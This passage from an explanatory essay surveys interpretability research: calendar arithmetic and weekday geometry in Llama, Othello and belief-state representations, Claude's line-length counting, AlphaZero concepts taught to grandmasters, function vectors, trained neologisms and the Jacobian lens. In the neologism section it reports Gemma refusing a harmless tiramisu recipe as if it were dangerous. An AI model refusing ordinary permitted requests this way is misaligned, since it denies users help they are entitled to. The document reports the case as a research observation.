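Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, instead of going directly from August to February by rotating around a circle of months.

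They first looked for the part of the activations that carries the answer, then copied its contents from one prompt into another. The model tended to answer "February" when they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, and 14 when they copied from the question about August into an addition problem. Across all such copies from months to addition, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

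The copied activations also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15. Both mean March, so on a circle of months they would be the same point. The model's mistakes also fit addition better than rotation. Most came on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Rotation would make that step no harder than any other, but a model that adds has to convert 14 back into a month. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often calculated the correct sum, 30, and then failed to convert it.

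These results fit with those of Engels and colleagues because the two teams examined different stages of the computation. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at the name of the starting month or day. The model combines that month or day with the number in layer 18, at the last token of the question. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The model apparently converts a position on a circle into a number, adds, and converts the result back to a position on a circle near the end of the computation.

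The model adds using different circles from the calendar ones. They work like dials that go round once every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. The sum 22, for instance, is at 0 on the dial for 2, at 2 on the dial for 5 and at 2 on the dial for 10. Feucht and colleagues traced the dials to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Turning these off reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the others in that part reduced it only to 86%.

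A diagram of how this model does calendar arithmetic would therefore need to show the dials. A drawing of the weekday circle would accurately show something in the model but wrongly explain how it adds. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may still add by rotation. They also had to set the dials to ten times their usual strength to control the answers, which suggests that later layers use other information as well.

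### What lies between Friday and Saturday?

A circle showing the days of the week also has points between the days. The point halfway between Friday and Saturday might mean midnight, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens at such points. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activations along it in small steps. The probability of each answer rose and fell in calendar order: Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When they instead moved the activations in a straight line between two days, the most likely answer jumped between days that were not neighbours. Sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

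They also compared distances between activations with distances between the probabilities the model gave to its answers. For questions about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the curve but only 0.36 in straight lines. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89. Distances along the curve therefore matched the model's behaviour more closely than straight-line distances, especially for ages.

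Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activations around the same kind of curve but started in layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. They think the smooth changes in the earlier study came from intervening so close to the output, where the model has little computation left to do. On their view, the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

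Gupta and colleagues also tested whether natural phrases produce activations between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" moves it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same, but the shifts were never more than 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. If the circle represented time continuously and each day's point marked noon, the last minutes of a day should be about 26 degrees from that point.

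They then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway to Thursday. The predicted time changed by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not by position around the weekday circle.

Sentences expressing uncertainty about the day also did not fill the gaps. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. The researchers took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. After they subtracted what the seven versions had in common, the activations fell into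 seven clusters.

The better diagram is therefore a wheel with seven spokes and no rim. The direction of a spoke shows the day, and distance from the centre shows roughly how definite the sentence is about the day. A diagram, like a label, is a hypothesis, and testing the earlier one led to this more accurate drawing.

Some of this evidence is indirect. Gupta and colleagues assume that natural activations occupy the regions where small changes have little effect, and they say this needs more study. The separate names of the days also explain part of the stepped pattern, though not all of it. Gaps are unusually easy to find among the days of the week, since there is no day between Friday and Saturday. Colour and temperature are better candidates for a continuous curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that moving activations along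 curves for these two concepts changes outputs smoothly and predictably. Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work to apply their own tests to concepts like these.

### A game board and a triangle of beliefs

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes, small programs that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes could tell whether each square was empty and, if not, which player held it. When the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square, the model's next moves tended to be legal on the edited board, which is good evidence that the model uses its record of the board. Engels and colleagues list Othello positions among the properties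 that researchers have since found along single directions.

A list of sixty-four labels such as "white on c4" would give the complete position, but a reader would have to work out the straight lines of discs that legal moves in Othello depend on. A drawn board makes those lines visible, so Larkin and Simon's argument applies here too. However, the drawing also suggests that neighbouring squares have a special relationship inside the model, which the probes don't show. Each probe reads one square and could succeed without any such relationship.

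In the next case, the researchers predicted the shape before they looked for it. Suppose a hidden machine is in one of three states and prints a letter at each step. It prints A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.1 in each of the other two. An observer who has no idea which state the machine is in starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After seeing one A, she should give a probability of 0.8 to the machine having been in state 1 and 0.1 to each of the other states.

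We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The observer's belief starts at the centre, and seeing the A moves it towards the first corner. If the machine can also change state between letters, her belief then moves part of the way back. For some machines, the points her belief can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a network to predict the output of such a machine, called Mess3. They recorded the network's activations at every position and found a plane in which the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. A closer resemblance accompanied better predictions. A sentence such as "80% sure of state 1" could describe a single point, but the whole pattern would be hard to convey without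 a drawing.

A random plotting artefact would be unlikely to match such an intricate prediction. But the match and its link to better predictions are still correlations, and the network learned from artificial data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a very different fractal partway through networks trained on Mess3. That fractal comes from how the network combines earlier tokens, with less weight on those further back, so not every fractal in the network is a picture of its beliefs.

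Two quantities can also interact in a way that separate labels don't describe. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model represents its estimate of a distribution's mean and spread. The representations form a curved sheet, which the researchers could not rebuild by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. The labels "mean" and "spread" would both be correct, but they would not show how changing one quantity affects the representation of the other.

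### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) is the most complete case. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one has 42 so far. The word "tin" would fit, since it brings the line to 46 characters with the space, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model has to keep count itself because the tokens it receives don't come with a character count.

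When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among them. Yet a simple probe could predict the count from a single direction, accounting for 98.5% of the count's variation. An accurate probe can therefore suggest the wrong diagram, in this case one where the counts lie along a straight line.

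The curve twists through a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct without taking much space. If the model gave each count its own perpendicular direction, it would need 150 dimensions. If it put them all along one straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line were extremely long.

Some of the twists in the counting curve have no meaning of their own. Gurnee and colleagues imagined 150 points on a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and unrelated to the rest. When they squeezed these points into five dimensions, the circle acquired ripples. The ripples on the counting curve probably have the same cause, so there is probably nothing special about the counts where it bends.

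To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer and compared the effect with removing six random ones. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

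Drawing the curves made the next step of the calculation much easier to follow. The model has a second curve for the width of the line. An attention head, a component that lets the model use information from earlier tokens, rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. One head alone would fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different rotations together give a precise estimate. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted there would be others.

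The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. These two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to find inputs that mislead the model. They noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the last line break, also attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They also tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code. The more a pair drew the counting heads' attention away from the last line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

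A list of labels could also describe the count. A sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, splits the curve into ten features, and the researchers could closely rebuild the curve from these alone. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curve and the list are both true descriptions, but Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping at the features brings a "complexity tax", because the rotation of one curve becomes a large table of how each counting feature affects each width feature.

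The researchers would probably not have found the curves without the features. Their first attempts failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for, and they learned this from the features. But the features' exemplars all looked like passages with line breaks, so the researchers could tell the features apart only after making texts with known line widths and measuring how each feature responded to each count.

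This worked because people already know what a character count is and can vary it at will. It is much harder to draw a manifold for a quantity that nobody has thought to measure, because the researcher has no scale for arranging the points. She can still collect examples of the behaviour, even if she can't yet draw what they have in common.

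## Can a concept be passed on by demonstration or by a new word?

Chess coaches often teach an idea by setting puzzles that depend on it. The student tries each position, sees the right continuation and gradually learns when the idea applies, whether or not it has a name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used puzzles this way to teach people ideas that came from a machine.

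The machine was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is and which moves look promising, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although the network had never been trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people don't have.

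### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's choices

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass on to another to help with a task, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. To find the direction for a known concept, a researcher can collect positions that contain it. That isn't possible for a concept nobody has thought of, so they start from AlphaZero's choices. In any position, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with others that it rates as worse. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line than along the rejected ones.

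Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest

‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, and T is the length of the line. Keeping ‖v‖₁, the total size of v's entries, small leaves most of them at zero. Suppose the activations are [3, 1] on the preferred line and [1, 2] on the rejected one. The vector [1, 0] could represent the concept because its product is 3 on the preferred line and 1 on the rejected one, but [0, 1] could not because its products are 1 and 2. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula, so a program solving it must exclude that answer, for example by requiring a minimum difference between the two sides.

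The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which left fewer vectors that satisfied all the conditions.

They searched two late layers of the network, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmasters' games lack. In one of these layers, activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in human games, so variety doesn't explain the difference. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network and found that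 its early layers encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% for deeper layers. This fits the decision to look in late layers, though the loss of a human concept doesn't show that an unfamiliar one has replaced it.

### Filtering for concepts worth teaching

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn each concept. They collected prototypes, positions where the vector satisfies the same kind of inequality. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

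For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved faster on the concept's test positions when it trained on the prototypes. However, in the examples they report, training on the prototypes also improved its play on random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit was therefore not specific to the concept, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive.

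Next, they filtered for novelty. They had already limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions typical of human games, and again from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

N = E_human − E_AlphaZero

where E is the error that remains after rebuilding. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, N is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if N was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

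A positive score means that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. It doesn't prove that no grandmaster has had the idea, because a player may know an idea but seldom get a chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title took part in the study. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds and gave the players no labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

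| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it.

On one concept, a grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the concept's puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the advance, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to advance a pawn in front of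 White's own king.

Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what these puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description could fit a lot of good chess. They say the individual ideas are familiar but the combination is new, and that their description may not capture the whole concept.

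Demonstrations should be most useful here, because the researchers could supply examples of the concept but not a precise account of it. But they didn't give other grandmasters a written description, so the results don't show that words would have failed. A stronger player who studied the prototypes might find a better description, just as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson's circled photographs helped Biederman and Shiffrar find one.

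### Did they learn the concept?

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make this gain very unlikely to be luck, but that figure looks too small. With whole-number changes in this pattern, the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the gain would be more than twice its standard error, but the true figure could be higher. A cruder check is to count only the ten concepts on which scores changed. If each score were equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up about 5.5% of the time.

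The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The student network had a comparison lesson made of random positions, but the paper describes nothing similar for the grandmasters. They might have improved because they got used to the format or because the second set of puzzles was easier. They might also have learned something general, such as that the answer to these puzzles is usually a quiet move that breaks a familiar rule. The researchers raise this last possibility and reply that players this strong already look for surprising moves. That is reasonable, but the first player's jump from none to five could still have come from a change of approach to the puzzles.

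Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so a better experiment would also test each player after the lesson on puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If the players improved as much on those puzzles as on their own, they had learned a general lesson about playing like AlphaZero.

It would still be hard to tell whether the players had learned the concept or had only become better at similar positions. These are partly the same, because the researchers count a concept as learned when a player can apply it to a new position of the right kind. Hard negatives would help test whether the player responds to the similarity that AlphaZero uses. For the bishop concept, these could be positions that look like the prototypes but where provoking the pawn only wastes time. A player who understood the concept would leave the bishop alone, while one who had learned to prefer odd-looking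 moves would get these positions wrong.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions, which seems right. The study is good evidence that strong players can learn something from a machine's choices without verbal explanation, but weaker evidence that they learned 13 particular concepts.

### Demonstrations given to a language model

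Language models can also learn a task from examples. A prompt might pair "Japan" with "Tokyo", "Chile" with "Santiago" and "France" with "Paris", then end with "Egypt". The model will probably answer "Cairo". Its weights haven't changed, so whatever it has inferred about the task must be in its activations.

In 2023, Todd and colleagues introduced a way to extract this information as a function vector, an activation that makes a model perform the demonstrated task in another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed a related representation, the task vector, at about the same time. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) explains Todd and colleagues' procedure and extends it from examples to instructions.

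The procedure looks for attention heads that carry information about the task. The researcher gives the model many prompts with correct examples, keeps those it answers correctly, and records each head's output at the last token. The average output of a head is ā. She then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Paris and France with Santiago, which makes the task hard to infer. Next, she replaces one head's output with its average ā from the good prompts and measures how much this helps:

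effect = P(correct answer with ā inserted) − P(correct answer without it)

Both probabilities are for a prompt with shuffled answers. If inserting one head's average raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, that head's effect is 0.15. The researcher picks the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, 20 of them in this study, and adds up their averages for the task she wants:

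v = Σ ā

To use the vector, she gives the model a prompt that contains only "Egypt", with no examples, and adds v to the activations about a third of the way through the network. The model then tends to answer with the capital.

A function vector can therefore pass on a task without words or examples, but only to a model. A person who looks at v sees a list of numbers. The researcher infers what it does from the examples she chose, and she could be mistaken. Tokyo, Santiago, Paris and Cairo are also the largest cities in their countries, so the examples fit "largest city" as well as "capital". She could check which one the vector represents by trying it on Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney.

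### Do examples and instructions lead to the same representation?

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" removes that ambiguity. If the examples and the instruction led a model to the same internal representation, it would make little difference whether the task had been demonstrated or described once the model had worked it out.

Davidson and colleagues tested this on about 50 simple tasks, mainly with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. They had a larger model write instructions for each task and used the five that worked best. They used uninformative text of similar length and probability, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks, instead of prompts with shuffled answers. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no examples or instructions.

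The 20 most influential heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only seven heads in common in the smaller Llama models and four in the larger ones. Both overlaps are greater than chance would produce. The larger models have 1,024 heads each, so two random sets of 20 would usually share none.

The researchers also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their averages. These worked less well than ordinary function vectors. The drop in accuracy was usually smaller when they used instructions to choose the heads and examples to record the averages than when they did the opposite. They conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

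Adding both kinds of vector usually worked better than adding one. Part of the benefit probably came from a stronger push towards the task, since for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. The improvement might also mean that each kind contains information the other lacks, but it is less convincing evidence than the difference in heads.

Two vectors built from different heads could still represent the same task, such as "give the capital", just as two maps of a valley can use different symbols. However, the vectors aren't interchangeable, because those from instructions worked poorly when the prompt contained examples with shuffled answers. Davidson and colleagues see this as a problem for monitoring, since someone looking for a task representation found with examples could miss the same task when a prompt presents it another way.

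They also note that they can't rule out a common representation. Their method looks only at a small set of heads, and another method might find a shared representation elsewhere, such as in later layers. In the heads that both kinds of prompt used, the activations were more alike in later layers. For these tasks, a good description and a good set of examples both led the model to the right answer, but through partly different internal processes.

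### A new word for a concept

Once a person or model has learned a concept from examples, a name makes the concept easier to use again. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" instead of setting out several positions each time. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words, or neologisms, for what models represent and for human concepts that models get wrong.

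Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. An existing word can hide the difference. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a name like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the unit's version of sentiment may not match ours.

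Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that useful words have the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. Words can also be combined. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" or ask for a smaller house, which would be awkward if she had to describe a house each time. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but they think the description will often be too cumbersome to use in this way.

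Their method relies on the first step in a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. They add a new token w to the vocabulary and give it an embedding E_w. Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word, a preferred response y_c that shows the concept and a rejected response y_r that doesn't. Training chooses E_w to minimise the average of

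L(x, y_c, y_r)

where L gets smaller as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

In the first experiment, the researchers wanted Gemma, an openly available Google model, to write answers of a given length. The original prompts included requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words", and Gemma never met the limits on the test questions. The researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained its embedding on responses of the right length. Many more answers then fell within the limits. The original request was already clear to any human reader, so the new word made Gemma follow the request more often but did not express anything that English couldn't.

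The second experiment was about variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. If the right number were equally likely to be any of the nine, Gemma would have only about a 20% chance of finding it in 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance in 10 guesses. The researchers trained a new word on sets of responses in which a stronger model had tried to make each answer different from the previous ones. With this word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

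The third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a new word, "good_M", to produce the kind of answer that Gemma scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for an "extremely good_M" answer, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". The difference is modest, but the training examples never included "not", so the model could combine the new word with ordinary ones.

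When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good_M", Gemma refused, as though the recipe might be dangerous. The researchers had noticed that Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals. So they learned something about what Gemma treats as a good answer, but they learned it by reading its answers and scores.

### Asking a model what its new word means

A model that can use a new word might also be able to explain it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then asked the small model Gemma-3-4B what each word meant, though they had never trained it on descriptions of the words.

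One new word stood for answers a single sentence long, and Gemma's suggested synonyms for it included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in roughly the same way as the new word but wouldn't suggest short answers to a person.

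This way of checking an explanation is called plug-in evaluation. The researcher puts the explanation into the prompt in place of the new word and measures how much of the original effect remains:

gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

The training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap ((42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2)).

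Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word and had Gemini turn the replies into a longer description. The table shows how much of the gap the new words and the two kinds of explanation closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
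| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did almost as well as the words on average, and far better than single synonyms. This is fairly impressive, since Gemma's only information about the words was how they affected answers.

However, an explanation can score well and still mislead a person. The description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with, for example, a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because it produced answers that were more wrong than the training examples. But a reader would expect gibberish from that description, when a wrong answer can be a fluent, complete sentence. Natural-language autoencoders have the same weakness, because a description can lead another model to the right result without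 being true.

Some of the synonyms probably came from the word each new embedding started as, rather than from what the embedding learned in training. The researchers began each one as a copy of an existing word that they considered neutral. For short answers, the starting word was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For frequent use of "like", the starting word was "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

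Even the supposedly neutral request for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers. Researchers should therefore check how much effect an unrelated adjective has before treating an odd synonym as a discovery.

A description of a behaviour is also hard to separate from an instance of it. The researchers' questions used the new word in a way that triggers its effect, and they suspect that Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma's replies contained "like" rather than finding a statement about the word. Similarly, the word that causes wrong answers may make a model answer wrongly when asked what the word means. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can explain their new words.

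Most of these concepts already had English names, which the researchers used to generate the training examples. One exception is a property they call "likely", meaning that a Gemini model would assign the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. It comes from an experiment with three words at once, which also included words for short answers and for answers that contain more numbers. "Likely" is easy to define but hard for a person to recognise, like the category "more thick than tilted", whose correct description did not help Rosedahl and colleagues' students.

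Gemma produced "likely" answers 28% of the time after seeing five examples in its prompt and 67% of the time with the trained word. For short answers, the examples worked better, with 92% compared with 74% for the word. When the researchers asked for all three properties together, the combined score, a harmonic mean that is low if any one property is rare, was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. A new word can therefore give a model a concept that a few demonstrations don't. But the words were trained on many more examples, so this doesn't show that a word conveys more than demonstrations based on the same evidence.

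### What does a new word teach people?

An obvious objection to neologisms is that a word defined only by a model's behaviour teaches people nothing. If a researcher tells her colleagues that a model now understands "blick", they still need examples or a description to learn what the word means.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim partly agree. They distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, and claim that a new word solves only the problem of referring. Their own examples support this, since they mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which has no exact English equivalent, and immediately explain that it means a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes with friendship. Readers learn something from the explanation, though a Dutch person who has spent many evenings in such company knows more.

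The objection is right about the word on its own, despite the evidence that names help people learn. In Zettersten and Lupyan's experiments, people benefited from having names for colours they could already recognise, whereas "blick" starts with no meaning for anyone but the model. Its embedding is no easier to read than any other list of numbers.

But a trained word also gives people a way to get more examples. A researcher who has ten "blick" answers can ask for a hundred more, on subjects she chooses. She can compare the same recipe with and without the word, or ask for an answer that is "blick but polite" to see which parts of the concept remain. A fixed set of photographs or puzzles gives her only the contrasts that somebody else included. For example, the blog post reports that Gemma's answers to the word "lack" have a clipped tone that they don't have when somebody asks for a single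 sentence. By reading the answers, the researchers noticed that the label "single-sentence answer" had left out part of the word's learned meaning.

Neither of the two papers reports a test of whether people learn a concept in this way. Researchers could train a new word, such as "blick", on a concept with no familiar name and divide volunteers into three groups. One group would read ten answers to prompts containing the word, another would read the model's description of the word, and the last would spend the same time asking the model for "blick" answers. Everyone would then see pairs of new answers and choose the one that came from a prompt with the word. The other answer should be a hard negative. For example, if "blick" answers are usually short, it could come from a prompt that asked for a short answer. If the last group did best, the word would have helped people learn, even though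 it meant nothing to them at the start.

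## Do language models compute with content they do not put into words?

To finish the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. It can do this without writing "spider". That word may still describe something inside the model, if one pattern of activity stands for spiders and the model uses that pattern to reach its answer.

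Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a model's vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instead started from the tokens a model already has and looked for the activity tied to each one. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that a small part of the model's activity, organised around words, carries out much of its unspoken reasoning, while a great deal of other computation happens outside that part.

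### From activations to a list of words

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to a model's activations at one layer while the model reads a word. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that word and later ones. Because the final activations determine what the model writes, she can calculate how the change affects the score of every token in the vocabulary.

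A table called a Jacobian records the effects of such changes. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses an average of many Jacobians:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final list at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 varied texts.

Averaging across texts matters because a pattern can raise a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "eight" by 3 in a sentence about spiders' legs and by 0 in nine other texts, but raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all ten. The average increases are 0.3 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", so the lens associates the pattern mainly with "spider".

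To read a particular list of activations, the researcher calculates

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ translates the activations into the form used at the final layer, and norm adjusts their scale. W_U is the table the model uses to give each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability produces a ranked list of those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

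An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads the middle layers as if they already used the final layer's form. It works well near the output but less well in earlier layers. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, and it tends to skip the steps between the question and the answer. Nanda explains in his invited commentary that this happens because a learned prediction includes whatever later layers usually compute from the current activations. A tiny change to the activations, he explains, is too small to set off that further computation, so its effects mostly show what the activations already contain.

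Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of enough J-lens vectors might reproduce any activations. The J-space is much more restricted because it contains only weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

Most activations lie outside the J-space, but a researcher can find the nearest point inside it. For example, if the J-lens vectors are [1, 0] and [0, 1] and only one may be used, the nearest point to the activation [3, 1] is [3, 0]. This point is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is [0, 1]. The component's squared length is 9, which is 90% of the activation's squared length of 10.

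### A small component with a large effect

In Claude, the share is far smaller. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations after requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The median J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

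They tested both parts by asking the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the concept the model had chosen for another at every position in the text. When they swapped only the J-space components, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainders, adjusted to the same size, it was among them in 5%. That small effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

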